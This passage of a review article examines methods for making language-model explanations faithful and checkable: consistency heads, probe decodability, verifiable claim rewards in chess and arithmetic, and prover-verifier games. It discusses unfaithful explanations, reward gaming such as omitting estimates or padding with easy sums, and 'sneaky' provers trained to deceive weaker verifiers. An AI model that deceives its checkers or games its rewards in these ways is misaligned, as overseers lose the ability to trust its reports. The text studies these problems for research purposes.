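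Patching gave similar results. Replacing the explanation's hidden states changed the explanation-only head's score by 11.6 in the trained model and by less than 0.2 in four control models. This is unsurprising, because the head reads only the average of those states. The score for the emitted claim changed by 5.3 in the trained model and by 3.7 to 9.6 in the controls. The Lean runs therefore offer no clear evidence that the consistency loss made the claim depend more on the explanation.

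#### Go positions

For Go, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a four-layer network on 3,373 positions and tested it on 375 from other games. The consistency head predicted one of ten win-rate brackets from the hidden states over the commentary and was right 81.1% of the time. When the commentary came from a different position, the head's prediction matched the commentary's label in 55% of cases and the original position's in 14%.

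The small network's commentary came from templates, according to an appendix, although the paper illustrates the experiment with a human reviewer's remarks. The templates used stone balance, control of the centre and KataGo's own win probability, so the verifier's answer had already shaped the text. The head's accuracy of 81.1% shows that it could recover much of what the templates had encoded, but is little evidence of whether commentary by a person or a model would contain the same information.

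A separate claim head predicted the win rate as a number and was off by 2.8 percentage points on average. It did just as well without the consistency loss, at 2.7 points. Always guessing the middle of the correct ten-point bracket would give an average error of about 2.5 points if win rates were spread evenly within the bracket. So this head may also have been reading the bracket from the text instead of evaluating the position.

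#### FEVER

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which evidence supports a sentence, refutes it or does neither. The model's claim is the label, and the evidence takes the place of the explanation. In the model trained from scratch, a head that read only the evidence was right 44.0% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the control. It followed swapped evidence slightly more often than the control did, 39% against 34%. Ananthula and Kumarappan's summary gives 46% against 34%, but the 46% comes from a pretrained GPT-2, and the 34% appears to come from the model trained from scratch.

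When the head averaged over the whole sequence, its accuracy rose to 99.0%. The paper attributes the rise to clues in the wording of the sentence being checked. But when only the evidence changed, the head followed the new evidence 98.2% of the time, so it cannot have relied on the sentence alone. Pretrained GPT-2 reached only 84% with the same pooling, so another possible explanation is that the label leaked into the averaged text.

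### Whether decodability is necessary

Ananthula and Kumarappan say that decodability is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They are right that if an explanation's hidden states carry no information relevant to the claim, the explanation cannot have produced the claim. But they test whether one linear layer can find the verifier's label in the average of those states, which is a much narrower condition than carrying relevant information.

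Suppose an explanation establishes that a is even and b is odd, and the claim is that a + b is odd. The hidden states may encode the two facts separately, and the network may combine them only when it writes the claim. If each parity is coded as 0 or 1, the sum is odd when exactly one parity is 1, and a linear rule on the two numbers can get at most three of the four combinations right. A consistency head could therefore fail even when the explanation fully determines the claim.

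Something like this happened in the synthetic run with overlapping vocabulary. The control's emitted claim followed the swapped explanation in every case, while its consistency head scored 4.69%. The network used the information, but the head did not detect it, most likely because the head was untrained.

Mistaken claims are another problem, because the consistency head's target is the right answer rather than the model's answer. If a model misjudges selection sort as O(n log n) and honestly explains why, its hidden states may well encode O(n log n), and the head would then mark a faithful explanation as a failure. A high score is therefore better evidence that the network has the right answer available than that it is honest about its own answer.

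The evidence that decodability is not sufficient is much stronger, and it comes from ordinary probes as well as trained heads. A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe can also pick up a feature that merely correlates with its target.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. The probe reads true or false from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B, which they broke into thousands of simpler features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most heavily were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the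 probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a sharper split between what probes can read and what the model uses, in a network that solves sudokus and mazes. Removing the directions identified by probes had about as little effect as removing random ones, while replacing whole hidden states had a much larger effect. The split also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 14B often encoded a relation in a readable form but barely used it to predict words, while two Llama models scored fairly well on both.

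The same error is easier to make with a consistency head than with a probe, because training deliberately puts the label into the hidden states. In one synthetic run by Ananthula and Kumarappan, the head was right on every ordinary example. When they swapped the explanation, it still predicted the original label every time. Since the swap made no difference, the head was presumably getting the label from somewhere other than the explanation, such as the input, though they describe the result as perfect following.

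### Claim heads that settle on common labels

Claim heads can also look accurate while doing little more than predicting the most common label. In a separate Go experiment, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained nine claim heads on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, using 1,000 positions for training and 200 for testing. The heads' targets included the game phase, the score lead and the urgency of the next move.

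They reported macro-F1 alongside accuracy. The F1 score of a label combines precision, the share of its predictions that are right, with recall, the share of its true cases that the head finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For example, suppose there are four phases, 75% of positions belong to one of them, and a head always predicts that phase. Its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for the common phase and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 is 0.21.

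| Claim head after four epochs | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of the game | 75.5% | 0.326 |
| Score lead | 55.0% | 0.171 |
| Win-rate bracket | 31.5% | 0.177 |
| How contested the board is | 86.5% | 0.765 |

The phase head scored only a little above the invented example, so it probably very rarely got the less common phases right. The head for score lead, which has seven labels, looks similar. The only head that did well on both measures was the one for how contested the board is.

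Averaged over all nine heads, macro-F1 peaked at 0.321 after the fourth epoch (pass through the data) and fell to 0.312 after the fifth, while accuracy rose from 55.4% to 56.2%. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest overfitting or collapse towards common labels as the cause. Overfitting seems likelier, because macro-F1 on the training positions was still rising, from 0.396 to 0.457. The dip could also be noise, because there were only 200 test positions. The wide gap between accuracy and macro-F1 in most heads is better evidence of collapse than the dip is.

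### Correct claims beside the wrong explanation

The difference between a readable label and a faithful explanation is most visible in the code experiment. The programs were short synthetic functions, and the model made as many as 12 claims about each, covering running time, memory use, type of algorithm, bugs and so on. In the selection sort example, where the prose described summing a list, the model also correctly claimed that memory use was constant and the code was correct. The prose also said that memory use was constant, which is true of both selection sort and summing a list.

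The model misdescribed other functions too. For a Caesar cipher, which shifts letters along the alphabet, it described a search for the longest palindrome in a string and diagnosed a bug in it. For a test of whether a number is prime, it described a recursive binary search. The explanations were fluent, but they gave the right running time in only about 18% of the cases that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed, whereas guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time. In a manual review of 20 explanations from each of four training variants, none described its code's behaviour correctly.

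The 98.6% head accuracy comes from an earlier run, whose tokenizer garbled the output. The fluent examples come from repeat runs with GPT-2's standard tokenizer. In the repeat with all 12 claims, the head scored 100% and the model emitted about 98% of its claims correctly. Without the consistency loss, the model emitted just as many claims correctly, and its prose overlapped with the reference explanations just as much. The loss made the labels readable from the hidden states over the explanation but changed almost nothing a user would see.

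To test whether the networks were too weak, Ananthula and Kumarappan compared a pretrained GPT-2 with an identical network trained from scratch, using three random seeds each. Both reached 100% head accuracy, and their prose was of similar quality. They conclude that the training objective causes the gap, not the model's capacity.

A simpler reason is that the training explanations were deliberately mismatched, so the next-token loss rewarded exactly the kind of prose the model went on to write. A more capable model would only have learned the mismatch faster. The experiment does show that a head can score perfectly while the prose is entirely irrelevant. It cannot show how often this happens when the training explanations are accurate. The same templates also produced matching explanations, so the natural comparison would be to train on those with and without the consistency loss.

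The mismatch also makes it unclear what information the head used. In the 12-claim run, its predictions almost always followed a swapped explanation. If the wrong explanations had been random, their words would have carried no information about the labels. Perhaps each program was always paired with the same wrong explanation, so the head could identify the program from the explanation.

Ananthula and Kumarappan use "unfaithful" here only to mean that the prose and the claim refer to different algorithms. They do not claim to have shown which computation produced the claim.

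### Why a larger weight changes nothing

If the consistency loss doesn't improve the prose, one option is to give it more weight. Ananthula and Kumarappan raised its weight, λ_cons, from 1 to 10,000 on the pretrained GPT-2.

| λ_cons | Final consistency loss | Final next-token loss | Word overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000039 | 0.0624 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.000007 | 0.0623 | 0.205 |
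| 25 | 0.000001 | 0.0623 | 0.207 |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.0625 | 0.215 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.0622 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 0.0631 | 0.200 |

The head learns its task within the first epoch. A loss of 0.000039 means it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.99996, so the term p − y in the gradient is nearly zero. A higher weight makes the head more confident, which shrinks p − y further. At weights of 1, 5 and 25, the weighted loss is 0.000039, 0.000035 and 0.000025. The next-token loss is over a thousand times larger and keeps training the model to write the mismatched prose.

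Even a consistency loss that stayed large would not favour accurate sentences, because the network can satisfy it by storing the label in the hidden states over any words. So the mismatched data made the result much starker but was not its only cause.

Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the gradient has to reach the generated words, but one of their own variants suggests that this is not enough. They gave the head the network's next-token probabilities over the explanation instead of its hidden states, so the head's loss also depended on the output layer. With 12 claims, head accuracy fell to 55.0%, about the level of the random-label head, and the prose was no better. When they also removed the next-token loss from the explanation, the model stopped producing readable text by the third epoch. The head's loss rewarded output probabilities from which the head could recover the label, whether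 or not the words made sense.

Other methods have the model write out the verifier's information. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this for chess by training models to write out legal moves and the resulting positions. They report more factually grounded commentary. Ananthula and Kumarappan themselves recommend reinforcement learning that checks and rewards the claims a model makes.

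## Rewarding each intermediate claim: chess and arithmetic

An explanation usually contains several claims besides the final answer, and a program can check some of those too. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) based a reward on such checks and called the method verifiable process supervision. They tested it mainly on chess, where an engine can evaluate every move a model discusses. Compared with outcome-only reward, the method hardly changed how often the models found the best move, but it made their explanations considerably more accurate.

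### Putting claims where a program can find them

Free prose is hard to check automatically because a program must first identify the claims in it. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the form of the explanation in advance. They took 10,000 positions from the chess site Lichess and used analysis by Stockfish, a strong open-source engine, to write explanations of the three best moves in each. Every explanation makes the same kinds of claim in the same order, using the same stock phrases. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the models the format, so simple pattern matching could find each claim in their explanations.

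One sample explanation is about a capture by Black's rook, written Rxf4 in chess notation. It contains five of the seven kinds of claim that the verifier can score.

| Claim | In the sample | How the verifier scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | "captures the pawn on f4" | 1 if the piece and square are right, otherwise 0 |
| Check | Not shown | 1 if the model is right about whether the move gives check |
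| Forced mate | Not shown | Full credit for the right number of moves, some for a near miss |
| Continuation | Rxf4 Qxf4 | Agreement with Stockfish's line, weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four moves |
| Pawn score | "+3.20 pawns" | Full credit within 0.1 pawns of Stockfish, none beyond 3 or with the wrong sign |
| Win rate | "87.03%" | Full credit within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish, none beyond 10 |
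| Best move | "the best move is Rxf4+" | 1 if this move has the highest win rate in the explanation |

The best-move check compares the conclusion with the model's own estimates and does not use the engine, so a model can pass it even if all its estimates are wrong.

The pawn score and the win rate are really the same claim in different units. Lichess computes the win rate from the engine's score in hundredths of a pawn, cp:

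win rate = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · cp))

A lead of 3.20 pawns therefore gives a win rate of 76.5%. The sample's 87.03% would need a lead of about 5.2 pawns. Kim and colleagues may have put the sample together only as an illustration, but none of the seven checks compares the pawn lead with the win rate, though a program could do so without a chess engine.

### From claim scores to a reward

The total reward for a response is

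R = R_form + R_acc + λ · Σ wₖrₖ

R_form rewards the required output format and R_acc rewards the chosen move. Each rₖ is the score of one kind of claim, from 0 to 1, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. λ, which was 1 in these experiments, sets how much the explanation counts.

For numerical claims, the score falls linearly between the two limits in the table. A win rate that is 4 points off scores 1 − (4 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.61. A missing claim scores zero, so a model cannot avoid a low score by leaving out difficult estimates.

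Fixed rules score the claims, but R_acc, the score for the answer, comes from a learned verifier. This neural network has 270 million parameters and estimates the probability of winning after the chosen move. Its only inputs are the position and the move, so the wording of the explanation cannot influence it.

To see what the extra term does, suppose a model writes four explanations of one position. Two lead to a good move (R_acc = 1) and two to a bad move (R_acc = 0). Within each pair, one explanation has a claim score of 0.9 and the other 0.3.

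| Move | Claim score | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage, outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.37 | +1 |
| Good | 0.3 | 1.3 | +0.34 | +1 |
| Bad | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.34 | −1 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.37 | −1 |

When the move is good, training now reinforces the sound explanation four times as strongly as the unsound one. But it still reinforces the unsound one, and it still reinforces false sentences along with the true sentences around them.

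Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, send the reward to the relevant part of the text instead. For each logic problem, their model writes one section arguing that a statement follows from the premises, another arguing that its negation does, and a third arguing that neither can be proved. Lean checks the proofs of the statement and its negation. The advantage of a token is then

global advantage + λ · (advantage of the section that contains the token)

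where the global advantage depends on the final answer and the format. Average scores on six benchmarks rose by 1.8% to 6.4% over the strongest competing method, depending on the model. The full system also repairs rejected proofs at test time, so routing the reward cannot take all the credit. The section arguing that nothing can be proved contains no formal proof, so Lean cannot check its reasoning.

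### Weights that follow the errors

Some chess claims are much easier than others. The rules settle whether a move gives check, while a good continuation requires deep search. Kim and colleagues therefore give more weight to the claims a model gets wrong most often. After each training step, they update a running score μₖ for each kind of claim from its average score r̄ₖ in the latest batch:

μₖ ← (1 − α)μₖ + α · r̄ₖ

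The weight then depends on the remaining room for improvement, 1 − μₖ:

wₖ = exp((1 − μₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((1 − μⱼ)/T)

A lower temperature T concentrates the weight on the kinds of claim with the lowest scores, and a minimum weight keeps the others from dropping out. Suppose there are three kinds of claim with running scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and T is 0.5. The exponentials are e^0.2, e^1.0 and e^1.6, or about 1.22, 2.72 and 4.95, so the weights are about 0.14, 0.31 and 0.56. At the paper's setting of T = 1, the weights would be closer together, at about 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45.

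In the chess runs, all seven weights started at about 0.14. The weight for check claims fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps, while the weight for continuations reached 0.24 by step 300. (With seven claims and a fixed T of 1, no weight can fall below about 0.058, so this run presumably used the adaptive temperature that the paper also describes.)

But the training score for continuations stayed below 0.05 throughout. The formula measures how badly a model does on a claim, not how much it can still learn. If every response in a group scores close to zero on continuations, the continuation score barely distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, whatever its weight.

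Adaptive weights helped most when the model had first been fine-tuned on a million positions. The win-rate error was 18.7 percentage points with adaptive weights and 22.0 with fixed weights. After fine-tuning on the usual 10,000 positions, the gain was modest, so most of the method's benefit probably comes from rewarding the claims rather than from adapting the weights.

### Better explanations, nearly the same moves

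Kim and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on Lichess puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Move accuracy is the share of positions in which the model finds the best move, out of 27 legal moves on average. Win-rate error is the average gap between the win rate the model claims and the engine's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of positions in which the move the model names as best is also the one it gives the highest win rate.

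| Model and training | Move accuracy | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, full method | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

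All of these models first went through the schema fine-tuning. Outcome-only reward more than doubled their accuracy but damaged the explanations. Qwen3-8B went from discussing 2.2 different moves per position to 1.6, and some explanations listed the same move twice. With the full method, the number of different moves rose to 3.1. The models also played slightly better with the full method than with outcome-only reward, by 36 Elo points for Qwen3-8B and 74 for the Llama model.

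The claims are still often wrong. A win-rate error of 0.218 is about 22 percentage points, more than twice the error at which the reward for that claim reaches zero. Qwen3-8B described 61.5% of captures correctly, up from 39.9% after fine-tuning, and its continuations matched Stockfish's on 38% of moves. Only its claims about checks were nearly always correct, at 98.8%.

The error figures also include a penalty of 100 points for every missing estimate, so a high error can reflect missing win rates as well as inaccurate ones. With outcome-only reward, the smaller Qwen3-4B had a win-rate error of 1.0, or 100 points, and a consistency of zero. It had almost certainly stopped stating win rates, since it could hardly be wrong by 100 points every time. Kim and colleagues say that nearly 70% of the Llama model's predictions contradict its own win-rate analysis, but some of those cases may be omissions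 too. They note in the appendix that models trained with outcome-only reward often leave win rates out or give nearly identical ones for every move.

Qwen3-4B still found the best move 54.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% under the full method, so it did not need to write down win rates to choose well. This fits the earlier study of 40 puzzle tasks, where models often learned to answer without using their explanations.

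Kim and colleagues also asked three language models to rate explanations from 1 to 5. At matched accuracy, Qwen3-8B's explanations scored 3.42 with the full method and 2.58 with outcome-only reward and no schema. These ratings are weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. For clarity, the judges were instructed to favour specific evaluations and win rates, which the schema supplies by design, and for relevance, they were instructed to ignore whether the numbers were right. The same problem affects a comparison in which GPT-4o-mini's ratings replaced the rule-based checks as the reward. GPT-4o rated the resulting explanations 2.25 on average, against 3.42 for the rule-based method.

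### School arithmetic

For a second domain, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The verifier checked whether each written calculation gave the stated result and whether the final answer matched the explanation's conclusion.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Correct calculations | Answer matches explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
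| Outcome-only reward | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Calculations checked | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
| Match with answer checked | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Both checked | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

As in chess, the extra rewards improved the explanations and left answer accuracy about the same. More surprisingly, rewarding only the match between explanation and answer also raised the share of correct calculations from 0.658 to 0.863. Perhaps this reward kept the model working through the schema carefully, but no experiment tests this.

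The calculation check tests only whether each calculation is correct, not whether it helps solve the problem. If a problem asks how many pencils are in three boxes of four, the line "3 + 4 = 7" passes even though the problem calls for multiplication. The measure is the share of calculations that are correct, so a model could also raise it by adding easy, unnecessary sums.

*VideoVera* (2026), which applies claim rewards to questions about videos, guards against padding by comparing the model's claims with a reference list. Surplus claims raise the claim count without adding matches, and duplicates cancel the reward. But this method requires a reference explanation for every training question, whereas a calculator is enough to check arithmetic claims.

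### Whether the claims determine the move

To test whether the written claims influence the final move, Kim and colleagues edited the explanations and recorded how often the move changed.

| Edit | Outcome-only reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order of the win rates | 41.5% | 93.6% |
| Name a different move as best | 57.8% | 83.6% |

After training with the full method, the model's final move depends heavily on what it has written. This is partly intended, since the consistency reward reinforces choosing the move with the highest written win rate.

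The test does not show where the win rates came from. A model might already be likely to play Rxf4 once it has read the position, then write a high win rate to match. Editing the number would still change the final move, because the model has learned to play the move with the highest win rate. One way to check would be to force an answer before the explanation begins, as Yu and colleagues did with puzzles, and see how often that answer matches the final move. Kim and colleagues report no such test, and the results for Qwen3-4B make it hard to dismiss the possibility that the choice of move comes before the win rates.

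They also say that the full method holds up better when the prompt changes, but in their results it lost slightly more accuracy than outcome-only reward. With a prompt that allowed free-form reasoning, accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.494 for the full method and from 0.518 to 0.477 for outcome-only reward.

### Step-level supervision before and after programmatic checks

Researchers supervised reasoning steps before they had programs to check them, so *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used human annotators on GSM8K. Models trained on final answers and models trained to imitate human solutions had similar answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among correct answers, at least 12.4% had a wrong step after reinforcement learning on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for the best step-based method. The gap is uncertain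 because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition maths problems. They trained a verifier on these labels and used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of a set of test problems. On recent science and maths exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers. They did not train the solution-writing model on the verifier's scores, but they did fine-tune it to put each step on its own line, a simple forerunner of the chess schema.

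At the time, they saw "no simple way to automate process supervision". *LeanPRM* (2026) describes later attempts to replace the annotators, for instance by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer. These attempts usually still produce a learned verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this brings back the risk of gaming, which programmatic answer checks had removed.

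In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) found a domain where the schema already existed. Medical reviewers follow guidelines to judge whether a trial's design could have biased its results. For randomisation, they ask whether the trial reported its method, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the next assignment, and whether the groups differed at the start. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. The reward adds points at each stage for the right step and the right label, plus points for the final rating.

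With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.9% accuracy on the main test set, compared with 81.5% for outcome-only reward. It gained less on two other test sets, 2.1 and 3.9 points. Without the reward for the final rating, accuracy was 40.2%. Two versions that used learned judges for the steps scored 78.2% and 76.8%, both below outcome-only reward, although the paper's text describes them as improvements over it.

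The checks are called "rule-based", but they depend partly on a language model's judgment. A program compares the labels with reference labels that Llama 3.1 405B wrote after seeing the correct rating. Zelikman and colleagues similarly gave their model the answer as a hint. Two students checked 20 examples and found 96.7% of the labels correct. The reward also doesn't depend on the prose between the labels.

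Step rewards improved the answers here but hardly did in chess. This is probably because the risk rating follows from the step labels by rule, so better labels lead directly to better ratings, whereas a chess model can choose a move without stating a win rate. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded steps that the solution depends on, using programs that scored each action in three puzzle games without reading the model's reasoning. With these rewards, the model solved 80.6% of sudokus, compared with 29.0% when only the outcome was rewarded, though the two methods used different amounts of computation.

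### The case for and against fixed schemas

The practical case for a schema is strong. Because Kim and colleagues ran Stockfish before training, checking the claims added only about 20 seconds to a 610-second training step, while a language model judge made training about 25% longer. Confident or elaborate wording cannot bias a parser, and a developer can see exactly which kind of claim is failing. Fine-tuning on the schema may also help small models start learning. With outcome-only reward and no schema, Qwen3-1.7B never produced a correctly formatted answer, but after schema fine-tuning it reached an accuracy of 0.514.

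The main objection is that few subjects have both a natural list of claims and an easy way to check them. Even in chess, the schema leaves out most of what a student would want to know. The numbers in the sample explanation are closer to conclusions than to reasons. The explanation gives Black's advantage as 3.20 pawns, but not whether this is because of an exposed king, a trapped piece or something else. Sentences outside the schema don't affect the claim score, so the score gives a model no incentive to add good reasons or avoid false ones.

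The explanations are also stilted, because every candidate move gets the same phrases in the same order. Developers could write more checks, but strategic ideas such as an exposed king are harder to define than captures. They could also let the model write freely and have a second model extract the claims, but the second model can make mistakes.

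## Prover-verifier games: explanations a weaker checker can follow

Prover-verifier games need no schema, because a weaker model reads the explanation as free prose. The stronger model, the prover, learns to write solutions that let the weaker one, the verifier, tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call such solutions legible and hope that people will also find them easier to check. A 2024 experiment on school maths gives some support for this, but training for legibility raised the model's accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone.

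### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. Their game uses yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the input x and sends a message z, and the verifier then estimates the probability of each answer:

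verifier's loss = −log p(true answer | x, z)

prover's loss = −log p(yes | x, z)

The prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth, so the two cooperate when the answer is yes and compete when it is no.

In one experiment, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in a small image, but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. If the plus was the wrong colour, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it.

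Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to get a "yes". The verifier from the game still rejected the false claims, but another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the true answer, accepted every false claim. (The paper reports a precision of zero and a recall of 100% for this second verifier, which cannot both be right, so the zero must be the share of false claims it rejected.) A verifier trained only with honest provers can learn to accept any message that looks like a "yes", which a dishonest prover can easily copy.

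The order of moves matters too. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best option is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the players' strategies are in equilibrium exactly when they are complete (some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim) and sound (no prover can convince it of a false one). Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this result fails when its restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed.

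### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the game to language models. The prover writes solutions to school maths problems, and a program compares each final answer with a key. One network plays both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. Both should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong.

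Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. The examples come from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover starts from its original weights and learns, by reinforcement learning, to earn high rewards from the new verifier.

Only the collection of solutions changes from round to round. A solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next.

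For a right solution z₁ and a wrong solution z₂ to the same problem, the verifier's loss is

−log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂))

where V is the verifier's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. A small extra penalty keeps the scores near zero.

The prover's reward depends on V′, which is a solution's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Any solution with a V′ of zero or less earns −1. Above zero, the helpful prover earns V′ for a right answer and −V′ for a wrong one, and the sneaky prover earns the reverse. Here is an invented batch of four solutions:

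| Verifier's score | V′ | Answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.5 | Right | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.0 | −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −1.0 | −1.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the helpful prover earns less for a right answer that the verifier finds unconvincing than for the wrong answer in the row above. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness. They also tried the reverse order, but the two roles then developed distinct styles, which even a tiny classifier could tell apart throughout training. A verifier can score well on such data by recognising the style, without checking any maths.

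Unlike outcome-only reward, this method can reward two correct solutions differently because of how they are written. But the verifier's labels still depend only on final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct, and the labels don't identify which step of a wrong solution is at fault.

### The test on human readers

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main experiment was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover on correctness alone. The baseline's solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, while the helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent.

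OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured legibility by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, and together they made 15,983 judgements. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from models trained only for correctness as on those from less optimised models. With the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and ended up performing about as well as they had on the initial model's.

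So as accuracy rose, the game only kept solutions about as easy to check as they had been at the start, when the model had just been fine-tuned on human-written maths.

This accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with correctness-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap a legibility tax. They note that it may be overstated, because they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. Their results also date from 2024 and cover school problems that today's leading models solve easily.

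The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution repeated phrases such as "Let us introduce some useful notations" before giving a wrong answer. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. Another possibility is that a verifier that large can solve the problems alone, so training on its score does little to make the explanations clearer.

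Some evidence suggests a similar trade-off in newer models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models, gave partial traces to much weaker models, and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th in how much its traces helped. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, so an accurate model can still write useful traces. The test also measures something different from the 2024 experiment, because a trace that helps a weak model finish a problem may not help it spot a mistake.

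### Why the sneaky prover is needed

Sneaky solutions give the verifier harder mistakes to learn from than those a prover makes by accident. In one sample problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution set up every step correctly but stated that 5 times 9 is 36, an error a calculator would catch. By the third round, a calculator would have missed the error, because the arithmetic was correct but the solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

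This training made the verifier harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers to attack it, and the attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, though longer attacks or other methods might have.

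They also tried a version without roles, which rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. In each round, the prover trained until its accuracy fell below 20%, and the verifier then learned from the resulting mistakes. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but human accuracy did not improve significantly. This is weak evidence that people benefit from the separate sneaky role, because it comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements. The finding that people got worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds comes from the same pilot. The 2021 frozen-verifier test is a better argument for using some kind of adversary.

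Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that it could use this skill to manipulate people. In the OpenAI experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different prompts, so deploying the helpful prover would mean deploying a model also trained to deceive.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite its solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A faithful translator then rewrites the solver's solution, while a sneaky translator, which also sees the correct answer, writes a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The verifier learns to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in both translators' output.

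Let v′ be the verifier's score after rescaling within a group of solutions to have mean zero and variance one. The rewards are:

| Translation | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|
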